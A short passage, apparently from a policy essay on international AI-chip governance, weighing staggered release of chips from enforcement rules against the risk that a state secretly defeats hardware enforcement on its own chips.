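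Staggered commitments would moderate both dangers. If a quarter of each member's chips came free of the rules every three months, a collapse would take a year instead of a day, and no honest member would have to wait for a cheater's signature. But a state that had secretly defeated the enforcement on its own chips could use all of them freely from the start, while its rivals waited up to three months for the first quarter of theirs.
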